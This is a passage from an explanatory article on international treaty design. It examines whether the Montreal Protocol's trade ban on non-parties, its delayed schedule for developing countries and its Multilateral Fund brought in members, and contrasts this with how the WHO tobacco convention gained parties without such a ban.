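Under Article 16, the Protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The consumption requirement was harder to meet than the number of ratifications. Because of it, the Protocol, unlike the tobacco convention, could not take effect with small consumers alone, however many ratified. The clause named no country and gave none an explicit veto, but any group of states with more than a third of consumption could have prevented the Protocol from taking effect by not ratifying it.

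The consumption requirement also reduced the trade ban's harm to members. Once members accounted for two-thirds of consumption, their main suppliers and customers were likely to be other members, while outsiders had to look for new ones. The import ban began a year after the treaty took effect, so a hesitant government could see who had joined before it lost any trade.

Amendments have had lower thresholds. Those agreed in Copenhagen and Kigali each needed twenty ratifications, with no minimum share of consumption.

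### Delay and money for developing countries

Article 5 gives developing countries a later schedule. A developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person a year, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. It could then postpone the controls for ten years but had to stay below that limit in the meantime, which for a country of 50 million people meant at most 15,000 weighted tonnes a year. For CFCs, the gap in final dates grew to fourteen years because industrialised countries moved their deadline up to 1996, while the developing countries' ten years still ran from an older deadline of 2000.

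Developing members were allowed to use CFCs until 2010, but those without a CFC plant had to import them. The Protocol therefore let industrialised parties exceed their own production ceilings to meet developing members' "basic domestic needs". This allowance shrank from 2003 and ended in 2010.

Developing countries also needed money to replace their equipment. The Multilateral Fund, which started work in 1991, covers their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. For example, the Fund can pay to convert a refrigerator factory's production line, but not for the factory's ordinary running costs. Industrialised parties contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues. If consensus fails, major decisions about the Fund need a majority of the paying countries and a majority of the receiving countries.

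According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, governments pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025. The Fund approved $4.49 billion of spending and paid out $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The Fund lists three-year budgets that rose from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26.

The next budget, for 2027–29, is smaller. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money, as the Ozone Secretariat reported. The rest is unspent money from earlier years. The Protocol's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate, though it is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate.

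A state has to join to get this money. The Fund was part of the London Amendment, so a state that ratified only the 1987 text had no claim on it. Armenia was in this position in 2003. The parties told it in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/27* that it had to ratify the London Amendment before it could receive funding. In the same decision, they congratulated Armenia on complying with the freeze on CFC consumption without financial help.

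In the mid-1990s, a developing country with no CFC plant of its own was better off joining the treaty, even if it wanted to keep using CFCs for as long as possible. As a member, it could buy CFCs from other members until 2010, export refrigerators to them and get grants to convert its factories. A non-member could not get grants, and it could buy CFCs from members or export refrigerators to them only if it cut its CFC use enough to earn the exemption.

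A country that made its own CFCs, mostly for domestic use, had less to fear from the ban. It stood to lose export sales of refrigerators and air conditioners, but not its supply of CFCs. For such a country, the delay and the grants probably mattered more.

The three measures also offset each other's weaknesses. The trade ban discouraged states from holding out for a larger payment. The delay could have let developing members become suppliers to the rest of the world, but the ban on exports to non-members prevented this, and the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person restrained their consumption at home. All 198 eligible states and regional organisations have joined, though this does not show how much the trade ban contributed.

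### The next ban, due in 2033

Manufacturers adopted HFCs as the Protocol phased out CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires parties to cut HFC production and consumption by 80 to 85% over several decades. A state cannot ratify it unless it has also accepted the Beijing Amendment, so no government can accept the HFC controls while skipping those on HCFCs.

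A year ago 169 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). China and India had joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022, while Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had joined only in the preceding two months. By 18 November 2026 the number was 176 of 198, according to an allAfrica report. The 22 that have not joined include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Ukraine, Algeria, Libya, Sudan, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and none of the 22 is among the world's largest economies. The 175 parties in October accounted for over 92% of the world's population, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

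States that have not joined the Kigali Amendment have lost little trade so far, because its ban on trade with non-parties has not yet started. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the ban on importing HFCs from non-parties and exporting HFCs to them takes effect on 1 January 2033, provided that at least seventy parties have ratified. More than seventy already have, so the ban needs no further vote. It will start fourteen years after the amendment took effect, whereas the ban on importing CFCs from non-parties started one year after the original treaty took effect.

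Iran, Iraq and Qatar would also not have to cut their HFC use this year if they joined today. They belong to a group of mostly hot developing countries, including India, whose HFC limits begin only in 2028.

By 2033, the choice of whether to join will be much as it was for CFCs. Industrialised parties will be limited to 30% of their baseline, the earlier level from which the treaty measures cuts, while developing parties will still be allowed 90% of theirs. A developing country outside the amendment will have no limit on HFCs, but it will have to make its own or buy them from another outsider, unless the parties exempt it under paragraph 8. China, the United States, the European Union, Japan and India have all joined, so an outsider will have few sellers. The Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling* (2026) reports that the Fund spent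 $295.6 million on the HFC phase-down over ten years.

The HFC ban is narrower than the CFC ban because it has no list of products containing the chemicals. Under the Protocol, a state that has not joined will still be able to sell members air conditioners filled with its own HFCs after 2033.

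## What is the evidence that trade measures against outsiders work?

Supporters of trade penalties in other treaties often cite the Montreal Protocol, because its original text banned trade with non-parties and every eligible state has joined. The evidence suggests that the ban helped to bring in countries that depended on exports, once the biggest economies had joined or were about to, but that it probably would not have brought in China or India without financial aid. Governments also had several other reasons to join, some of them strong, and no study has measured the ban's separate effect with much precision.

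### Who joined, and when

The order of events is the simplest evidence available.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments agree on the Protocol, including the trade ban; about two dozen countries join initially |
| January 1989 | The Protocol takes effect |
| January 1990 | Parties stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties |
| June 1990 | Parties meeting in London agree to create a fund for developing countries |
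| June 1991 | China joins |
| 1992 | South Korea and India join |
| September 1997 | The Protocol has 163 parties, and 24 states remain outside |

For nearly three years, developing countries knew about the trade ban but had no promise of a fund. Very few besides Mexico joined in that time, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by an organisation of mostly rich countries. Membership grew rapidly after the London meeting. By 1997 the 24 non-parties had about 120 million people in total, and none made or used much of the controlled chemicals. Most were newly formed states or countries at war, so they probably had not stayed out to free-ride.

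Even so, industrialised countries took an average of 4.7 years to ratify the original Protocol, and developing countries took 6.9, according to *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023). The 1990 and 1992 amendments did not reach universal ratification until 2012, and the 1997 and 1999 amendments did not reach it until 2014. If the trade ban put pressure on the last few dozen states to join, it worked slowly.

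### South Korea, China and India

South Korea is the best evidence that the ban worked. Its factories met 36% of domestic demand for ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. By early estimates, switching to other chemicals would cost much more than the new fund was likely to pay. But Korea also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol's trade provisions threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD's account of this decision draws on Duncan Brack's 1996 book *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*.

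The restriction that mattered most to Korea, on goods made with CFCs but not containing any, never took effect. The parties judged it unfeasible in 1993, the year after Korea joined. If Korea joined because it feared for its electronics exports, it was persuaded by a threat that the parties could not have carried out.

Korea may not have joined only because of the trade measures. It counted as a developing country when it joined, so it may also have hoped for money from the fund, though it later agreed not to draw on it.

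China and India had less to fear from the ban because they could supply their own large markets. Both said they would join only with adequate financial help. At a London conference in March 1989, the Chinese delegation attacked the Protocol as unfair. A study by Touche Ross, which Britain's aid agency issued as a draft report, estimated India's extra costs at $1 billion between 1990 and 2010 (Gallagher 1992, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*). India's negotiators argued that countries should be able to get money before they joined.

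The parties responded by setting the fund's first three-year budget at $160 million and agreeing to raise it to $240 million if other states, such as India and China, joined. The United States had at first strongly opposed any fund, apparently because it feared setting a precedent for more expensive environmental problems. Governments that were reluctant to pay were still willing to increase the budget by half to bring in India and China, which shows that they expected the trade ban to achieve little with those two countries.

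The ban may still have influenced India, which had been planning to expand its production and use of CFCs. Scott Barrett, whose models treat such bans as a way to create a tipping point, thinks the ban and the promise of payment both mattered. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which presents his argument, India joined once it had that promise and saw its potential export market shrinking.

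China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, although the firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased theirs. The fall came before the parties' ban on importing refrigerators from non-parties, which began only after their product list took effect in May 1992. Foreign buyers may have been anticipating the ban, or they may have preferred CFC-free refrigerators anyway, in which case China would have faced much the same commercial pressure without a trade article. The OECD says the success of the firms that switched helped persuade China to bring forward its deadline for giving up CFCs and halons by five years.

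### What the ban was for

The trade ban's negotiators later disagreed about its main purpose. Some thought it was to get as many states as possible to join the treaty. Others thought it was to stop CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty, and that wider membership was a side effect.

How well the ban worked depends partly on which of them was right. If its purpose was to prevent relocation, it could have succeeded even if some small countries had never joined, as long as CFC factories did not move there. The OECD found very few documented cases of factories moving to escape the controls. It attributed this partly to the trade restrictions and partly to everything else that had widened membership, since a company can only move to a non-party if suitable non-parties remain.

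Gallagher notes that the major producers in Western Europe, North America and Australia had also jointly pledged not to sell or license the technology for making CFCs and halons to states outside the Protocol. The pledge did not cover finished products or whole production plants, but it made it harder for a non-party to start producing. It also went further than the treaty, under which governments only had to discourage such exports. The small number of relocations is therefore consistent with an effective trade ban but is not strong evidence for one, because the pledge could also help explain it.

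### Could the treaty have succeeded without the ban?

One common explanation for the Protocol's success is that chemical companies already had substitutes for CFCs, so governments were agreeing to something easy. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this using 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. It counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned them each year, and compared the counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

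Before 1987, the numbers of patents and articles on CFC substitutes were low and flat. After the Montreal Protocol, patents rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group and articles by about 500%. A more conservative method, which combines comparison chemicals into an artificial match for the substitutes, gave increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. Patenting climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been keeping finished substitutes secret, since they would have had good reason to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty.

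This is good evidence against the claim that substitutes were ready in 1987. Some reductions were cheap even then, because users could recycle CFCs or waste less of them, but refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals. The study does not rule out that later members joined because costs had fallen. By 1992, when India and South Korea joined, companies had been working on substitutes for five years, and giving up CFCs looked easier than it had in 1987.

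Dugoua also argues that the trade restrictions made the treaty binding and so gave companies a reason to innovate. But the comparison is between chemicals, and the Protocol introduced its production limits and trade ban together, so the patent counts can't show how much each contributed.

A second explanation concerns the producers. Some companies, including major American ones, were already building expertise in next-generation chemicals and patenting them. Rabe (2026) argues that they saw an advantage in the Protocol's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies, which would speed up the worldwide use of their new products. DuPont, the leading US producer, had said in October 1986 that alternatives could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Its CFCs had come off patent by the late 1980s and no longer earned it large profits.

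Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone-depleting chemicals at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers industry changing its mind later than this. Andersen told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the treaty until it was signed, thought they had blocked it, and were "flabbergasted" when governments reached a deal. They disclosed almost nothing at an event on alternatives that Andersen hosted in Montreal before the signing. Once the treaty existed, they found they could do much more than they had expected.

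These accounts can be reconciled, since a company can lobby against a treaty while preparing to profit from it. The producers' change of side helps explain why industrialised countries agreed to the Protocol and then tightened it so quickly. It explains less about South Korea, which had a growing CFC industry of its own. The producers may have had some influence there too, because large multinationals had made clear that they were abandoning the old chemicals, and an exporter might not want to be left with outdated technology.

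American self-interest is another possible explanation. In Barrett's early models, governments agree to a treaty only when it costs them little compared with what they gain, which implies that they would have done much of what it requires anyway. The United States had a lot to gain. Research cited by the OECD estimated that without restrictions, the country would have about 6,500 more cases of skin cancer per million people in 2100 than under the Protocol as amended in 1992. The rate in the 1990s was about 2,000 per million.

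The United States had also banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, before there was a treaty. But aerosols were an easy case because a pump could replace the propellant. American industries still used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, so the country had done much less alone than it later did under the Protocol. American self-interest better explains why the United States wanted a treaty than why other countries joined.

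The strongest alternative to the trade ban as an explanation for why states joined is payment to developing countries. It fits the timing and what China and India said they wanted, but it fits South Korea less well. The money was not generous, since Touche Ross estimated India's costs over twenty years at more than four times the whole fund's first three-year budget. Payment also encouraged some countries to acquire CFC production capacity quickly to qualify for more compensation.

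The OECD concluded that the fund and the ban worked in sequence. The fund was critical in bringing in China and India, which together had nearly 40% of the world's population. Once they joined, so little of the world market remained outside the treaty that nearly every other country was better off joining too. This matches the tipping point in Barrett's model, except that money, rather than a participation clause, got the treaty past it. But this is an interpretation of events, not a measurement, and the OECD considered it impossible to separate the importance of the various factors.

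Two of the Protocol's amendments allow a rough comparison of ratification with and without a trade ban in force. Trade bans under the London Amendment of 1990 began in August 1993, and 116 states had ratified it by September 1997, seven years after its adoption. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, on HFCs, will not bring a trade ban until 2033, yet 169 parties had ratified it after nine years. But the Protocol now has more parties, most have had decades of practice with ozone rules, and they know that a ban is coming. Still, Kigali shows that an amendment can attract most of the world's states without a trade ban in force, at least when it comes with funding and belongs to a treaty they have already joined.

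### Statistical studies of ratification

Historical cases show what governments said and when they acted, but not what they would have done without a trade ban. Economists have tried to estimate this from the pattern of ratifications.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, treats joining as a game in which every government still outside decides in each period whether to join. Membership becomes more attractive over time, for example because substitutes get cheaper. Each new member may also give the remaining states less reason to join, as when outsiders can free-ride (economists then call participation a strategic substitute), or more reason, as under a trade ban (a strategic complement).

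Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate which effect was stronger and how large it was. Wagner then simulated ratification under different assumptions to explore what caused the effect. According to Dugoua, Wagner argues that the trade measures ensured almost universal ratification.

This is the most direct statistical support for the trade ban, but it depends heavily on the model. Each country ratifies the Protocol only once, so the dates alone do not show whether a country joined because others had or because it was responding to the same news as they were. For example, the June 1990 agreement on a fund could have produced a cluster of ratifications even if no government cared what the others did.

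States can also influence each other without a trade ban. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimated how one country's ratification changes the probability that others will ratify. For example, US ratification of the UN climate convention, which has no trade ban, affected Russia's probability of joining it. It also affected Mexico's and Russia's probability of joining a separate treaty on desertification. Some ratifications made other states less likely to ratify. So if one ratification of the Montreal Protocol led to another, the trade ban is only one plausible reason.

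Lundberg and colleagues studied a different link between trade and treaty membership: clauses in some regional trade agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. They found 44 agreements with such clauses, beginning with the North American Free Trade Agreement and a common market in eastern and southern Africa, both of which took effect in 1994. They then tested whether countries with more trade agreements, and more of these clauses, ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner.

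For each amendment, the study estimated the chance that a country that had not yet ratified it would do so in a given year. It used two statistical models. One adjusted for a country's income group, region and developing-country status. The other, the preferred model, compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for events that affected every country in the same year. The ranges below come from both models.

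| Amendment | Increase in yearly chance of ratifying, per trade agreement | Further increase, per ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These are proportional increases. If a country had a 20% chance of ratifying the London Amendment in some year, one more trade agreement would raise that to about 28%, and an ozone clause in the agreement would raise it to about 35%.

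Every estimate points in the same direction, which gives some confidence that the connection is real. Its size is much less certain, because the two models' estimates sometimes differ by a factor of five or more. Comparing a country with itself over time removes the influence of permanent differences, such as geography, but not the influence of a change of government. A new government that wants closer relations with the rest of the world may sign trade agreements and ratify environmental treaties in the same few years, without either causing the other.

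The study also leaves out the original Protocol, because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement contained an ozone clause. For the London and Copenhagen amendments, the clauses can only have affected countries that had not yet joined in 1994. The results are therefore more useful for judging whether such clauses get late members to join sooner than whether they help get a treaty started.

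Lundberg and colleagues think the trade ban explains part of what they found. Two countries that have just opened their markets to each other gain more if both have ratified, because the Protocol then doesn't restrict their trade in ozone-depleting goods. This is plausible, but the study did not compare amendments with trade bans to those without. It more directly tested a gentler device, in which a country gets better access to a market and accepts an environmental treaty as part of the deal.

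### Evidence from other treaties

One treaty is too small a sample to show whether enforcement makes treaties in general more effective. Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led a ten-year review of studies that measured the effects of treaties. Hoffman explained on the Democracy Without Borders website that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. The team then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

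The review behind Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The only consistent exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve the others. Poirier and Hoffman therefore suggest that enforcement could make environmental treaties, among others, more effective.

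This is at best weak evidence for trade bans on outsiders, because enforcement mechanisms usually apply to a treaty's own members. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the published plan for the review, lists legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples of such mechanisms. A treaty could punish its members severely and do nothing about states that never joined. Severe penalties for members might discourage states from joining if outsiders face none.

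The success of trade treaties is perhaps more relevant. A country that stays out of a trade agreement does not get the lower tariffs that members give each other, so free-riding is difficult. The ozone layer protects every country, whether or not it joins a treaty, but the Montreal Protocol's trade ban added a benefit that members could withhold from outsiders. The review did not test this explanation, though, and trade treaties differ from environmental ones in many other ways.

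The review also found that successful treaties seemed to work through social pressure and changing norms rather than slower legal processes. So the evidence that favours enforcement also gives some support to persuasion.

### The selection problem

The effects of any treaty are hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Suppose 60 out of 100 states have already decided to give up a chemical, and those 60 then join a treaty that bans it. A comparison will show that all the members and none of the outsiders have stopped using the chemical, so the treaty will look perfectly effective even though it changed nothing. Barrett raises a general version of this worry when he argues that governments mostly agree to treaties that cost them little.

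The mix of states that choose to join can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. According to *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, some governments ratify human rights treaties to enter an international organisation or avoid criticism, without intending to comply. Trade bans could attract similar members, because a government that joins only to keep its export markets has no other reason to follow the rules. Membership would then grow by more than restraint did.

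Drafters also choose their treaties' penalties. The governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol could threaten a trade ban because they included the main producers and consumers of CFCs, and because customs officers could identify many of the goods that contained CFCs. If treaties with trade bans had more members than treaties without them, the bans might be responsible, but so might the favourable conditions that made the bans possible. The laboratory experiments described earlier avoid this problem because the experimenters decided which groups could use which rules, but the participants were students rather than governments.

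The Montreal Protocol required little of many countries when they joined. Between 1986 and 1994, while industrialised countries were making deep cuts, consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, according to figures in the OECD review. South Korea's rose by about 15%. The protocol allowed these increases because its first limit on developing countries' CFC consumption, a freeze, did not begin until 1999.

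In 1987 even the industrialised countries agreed only to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. They did not commit to ending both until 1990 and 1992. Dugoua argues that the first limits, though mild, pushed companies to develop substitutes, which made stricter limits affordable a few years later. If so, the low initial cost helped the treaty work. By 1995, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved national plans had promised to finish their phase-outs before their 2010 deadline.

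The trade ban thus helped recruit states into a treaty whose early requirements were light and whose costs turned out lower than almost anyone had expected. South Korea, the country the ban most clearly influenced, could keep using CFCs for years after it joined. The Protocol's history contains no clear case of a trade ban persuading a state to immediately give up a technology that it valued highly and could make itself.

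## How does the tobacco convention manage without a ban on trade with outsiders?

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has 183 parties, nearly as many as the Montreal Protocol, and attracted them without a trade ban or a large fund for poorer members. The parties cover more than 90% of the world's population, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat. They include Zimbabwe, a major exporter of tobacco leaf, and Malawi, which earns much of its foreign currency from tobacco. Such countries could join because the convention mostly concerns how governments deal with smoking at home and leaves countries free to grow and export tobacco.

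### What the convention requires

The convention text from WHO (2003) deals mainly with demand for tobacco:

- Within three years of joining, a party must require health warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of every pack.
- Within five years, it must ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or restrict them if its constitution rules out a ban.
- It must protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport.
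- It should use taxes and prices to discourage smoking, but it keeps the right to set its own taxes.

Parties must also prohibit sales to minors, promote quitting and protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. Phrases such as "in accordance with its national law" soften many of these duties. The wording is weakest on tax, the measure that health researchers generally consider most effective.

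None of the convention's 38 articles restricts trade with non-parties or limits how much tobacco a country may produce. Cigarette makers have to print the importing country's warnings on their packs, whether or not their own country has joined the convention.

A ban on trade with non-parties would have achieved little because the tobacco convention, unlike the Montreal Protocol, sets no limit on supply that imports could undermine. If Thailand stopped buying cigarettes from Indonesia, a non-party, Thai smokers could switch to cigarettes from Japan, which is a party, and their health would not improve.

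Some members would also have opposed a ban. When Brazil, the largest exporter of tobacco leaf, ratified the convention in 2005, it declared that the convention did not prohibit growing tobacco. It added that it would not support using the convention for "discriminatory practices to free trade", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*.

Poorer members get little money for joining. The convention encourages the use of existing aid channels, which provided just $70 million for tobacco control worldwide in 2017. That figure comes from *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment* (2019), by Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon, who worked for the Framework Convention Alliance, a campaign group. The paper also cites a WHO estimate that an effective programme would cost most low- and middle-income countries 11 cents per person a year,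 when their governments were spending a cent or less.

### Who stays out, and why

Argentina, Cuba, Haiti, Morocco, Switzerland and the United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Indonesia and the Dominican Republic did not sign.

The United States signed the convention in May 2004, but no president has asked the Senate for the two-thirds vote that ratification requires. During the negotiations, American officials objected to the advertising ban on free-speech grounds and wanted states to be able to opt out of individual articles. The final text forbids opt-outs, but it largely meets the free-speech objection by letting states restrict advertising if their constitutions prevent a full ban. The remaining obstacle is therefore probably political.

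Indonesian governments have cited the livelihoods of tobacco farmers, clove farmers and cigarette workers as a reason not to join the tobacco convention. President Joko Widodo said in 2016 that he did not want Indonesia to join merely because many other countries had. Cigarette taxes also bring in nearly a tenth of the state's revenue. Indonesia is in a similar position to China and India in the ozone talks, because its companies sell most of their cigarettes at home and would have had limited reason to fear a trade ban.

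In Argentina, legislators from the tobacco-growing northern provinces have resisted ratification, and Congress has never approved the convention. Switzerland, where Philip Morris International and Japan Tobacco International run their worldwide operations, must bring its advertising law up to the convention's minimum standard before it can ratify. Swiss voters moved the law closer to that standard in February 2022, when they approved a ban on tobacco advertising that reaches children.

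The other holdouts' reasons for not joining are less well documented. Cuba and the Dominican Republic are both major cigar exporters, which may explain their reluctance even though the convention would not limit those exports.

### Why the gaps do limited damage

Unlike the states in the ten-state example, a country gains little by leaving tobacco control to others, because most of the benefit goes to the country that adopts the measures. Forrest and colleagues report that a 10% rise in cigarette prices cuts consumption by about 4% in high-income countries and 5% elsewhere. A government that raises its tobacco tax therefore gets a healthier population and usually more revenue, even if no other government does the same.

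Outsiders can get these benefits too. Argentina passed a national law in 2011 that required smoke-free indoor spaces and pictorial warnings and restricted advertising. In the United States, about 21% of adults smoked in 2005 and under 12% in 2022, according to surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In Indonesia, by contrast, roughly two-thirds of men still smoke, and Indonesians bear most of the resulting illness and death.

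Governments needed a treaty to do what was already in their countries' interest partly because the people who gain most, such as teenagers who would otherwise start smoking, have less political influence than cigarette companies and growers. A health minister can use the convention's deadlines and reporting duties in arguments with colleagues. But that helps only in countries whose governments are willing to join, and Indonesia's has not been.

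### Smuggling and foreign advertising

Cigarettes and advertising both cross borders, so a country's own rules can't fully protect it from either.

Article 13 requires each party to stop tobacco advertising that originates on its territory and reaches other countries, as far as its laws and technical means allow. A party that bans a form of advertising at home may also ban it when it comes from abroad and impose the same penalties. This right is hard to use against a website or broadcaster in a non-party, which the receiving country's courts may be unable to reach. The article also requires the parties to consider a separate protocol on cross-border advertising. They have not concluded one, but in 2024 they adopted guidelines on the subject that cover entertainment media.

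To combat smuggling, Article 15 requires markings on packs that help officials work out where a product came from and where it left the legal supply chain. In 2012, the parties adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, whose members must license manufacturers and traders and set up a system to track packs by a unique code on each one. Legal imports need codes too, including those from non-parties. But a factory in a country outside the protocol that makes packs for smugglers has no reason to add codes, and without them investigators may be unable to trace the packs.

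Far fewer states have joined the protocol than the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* lists 73 parties, most recently Albania, in May 2026. Both treaties needed forty ratifications, but the convention took effect 21 months after its adoption and the protocol nearly six years after. Another 18 states have signed the protocol without ratifying it, including South Korea, which hosted its adoption, and China, which makes roughly two-fifths of the world's cigarettes.

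Smuggling is also the problem on which parties to the tobacco convention most need other states' help, because a country cannot inspect a factory or a free port abroad. But Article 33 of the convention allows only parties to join its protocols. The United States and Indonesia therefore can't join the protocol on smuggling unless they first join the convention and accept its rules on advertising, warnings and other matters.

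Paraguay, long a major source of cigarettes smuggled into Brazil, did join the protocol in 2022. But membership doesn't guarantee enforcement. The European Union has been a party since the protocol took effect in 2018, yet its auditors recently found that fragmented enforcement was failing to stem illegal tobacco there (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks*). Some of this trade involves illegal factories inside the EU, which a ban on trade with outsiders would not affect.

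An estimated 11% or so of the world tobacco market is illicit, according to Life Science World's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation* (2025). Ending this trade could raise tax revenue by around $47.4 billion a year. The protocol's parties met in Geneva in November 2025, just after the convention's conference. They called for closer coordination of enforcement, more involvement of criminal justice agencies and stricter control of the supply chain, according to the trade magazine Tobacco Asia's *COP11 MOP4 prioritize regulation and enforcement*. These steps depend on the states that have joined and give outsiders no new reason to join.

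### Challenges in trade and investment courts

The convention lets parties adopt stricter rules than it requires, but those rules must be "in accordance with international law". International law includes trade and investment agreements, which companies and tobacco-exporting states have used to challenge tobacco controls.

One case was between two non-parties, Indonesia and the United States. In 2009, the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as fruit and clove but exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia, while most menthol cigarettes were American. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. In April 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the law discriminated against imported clove cigarettes. It did not rule out bans on flavoured cigarettes. The two governments settled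 in 2014, and the ban on clove cigarettes stayed in place.

Australia faced a broader attack after it passed a law in 2011 that required cigarettes to come in plain packs without logos or brand colours. Tobacco companies lost a constitutional challenge in Australia's High Court in 2012. Philip Morris Asia, based in Hong Kong, also brought a claim under an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim because it was an abuse of rights. The company had acquired Philip Morris's Australian business only in February 2011, ten months after the government announced its plan, so that it could bring the dispute under the treaty.

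Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia also challenged the law at the WTO. Ukraine dropped out. A WTO panel rejected the other four complaints in 2018, and Honduras and the Dominican Republic lost their appeals in June 2020. The Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia were outside the convention, but Ukraine and Honduras were parties to it. The convention had also covered Hong Kong since 2006, through China's membership. Joining the convention therefore did not stop governments from challenging another member's tobacco rules, or companies from using a member's territory to do so.

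Philip Morris also sued Uruguay in 2010, under an investment treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, which is not a party to the tobacco convention. Uruguay had required warnings on 80% of each pack and allowed only one version of each brand, so a company could not sell "light" and regular cigarettes under the same name. Philip Morris argued that these rules took away the value of its trademarks and treated it unfairly, and asked for about $22 million. In July 2016, the tribunal dismissed all its claims and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. One of the three arbitrators dissented in part, mainly over the rule on brand versions.

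The convention helped the defendants in these cases. The Uruguay tribunal cited it in support of Uruguay's measures, and the WTO panel in the Australian case treated its guidelines as evidence of an emerging international health policy. But even a failed challenge can slow other governments. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it might delay its own plain packaging until Australia's legal position was clear, and its law did not take effect until 2018. According to Tobacco Asia, the convention's parties agreed at their 2025 conference on measures concerning environmental harm, new nicotine products and the industry's legal liability.

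### Has the convention reduced smoking?

The convention's policies reduce smoking where governments fully apply them. Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures*, studied 116 countries that were parties to the convention and ten that were not. They counted how many of five measures each country had adopted at the strictest level on WHO's scale: high taxes, smoke-free public places, large pictorial warnings, a full advertising ban and help with quitting. They compared the change in that number between 2007 and 2014 with the change in smoking between 2005 and 2015.

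The average smoking rate among people aged 15 and over fell from 24.7% to 22.2%. Each additional measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.76) after adjustment for income, region and membership. The study found no evidence that the measures worked better in member states than in non-members, though ten non-members are too few for a precise comparison.

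Members did adopt more of the measures, adding an average of 0.83 top-level measures each between 2007 and 2014, compared with 0.4 for non-members. If the convention caused that whole difference, and each measure cut smoking by 0.94 points, membership reduced a country's smoking rate by about 0.4 points through these measures. The true effect could be smaller, because governments that already wanted to control tobacco were more likely to join. It could also be larger, because the count ignores partial steps such as a moderate tax rise. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) gives some reason to think membership itself matters. After accounting for each country's earlier policies, income and state capacity, it found that countries that had been members for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings.

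The convention's worldwide effect is harder to find. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) used cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, where over 95% of the world's cigarettes were smoked. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so they tested whether it fell faster after governments adopted the convention in 2003. They found no significant change.

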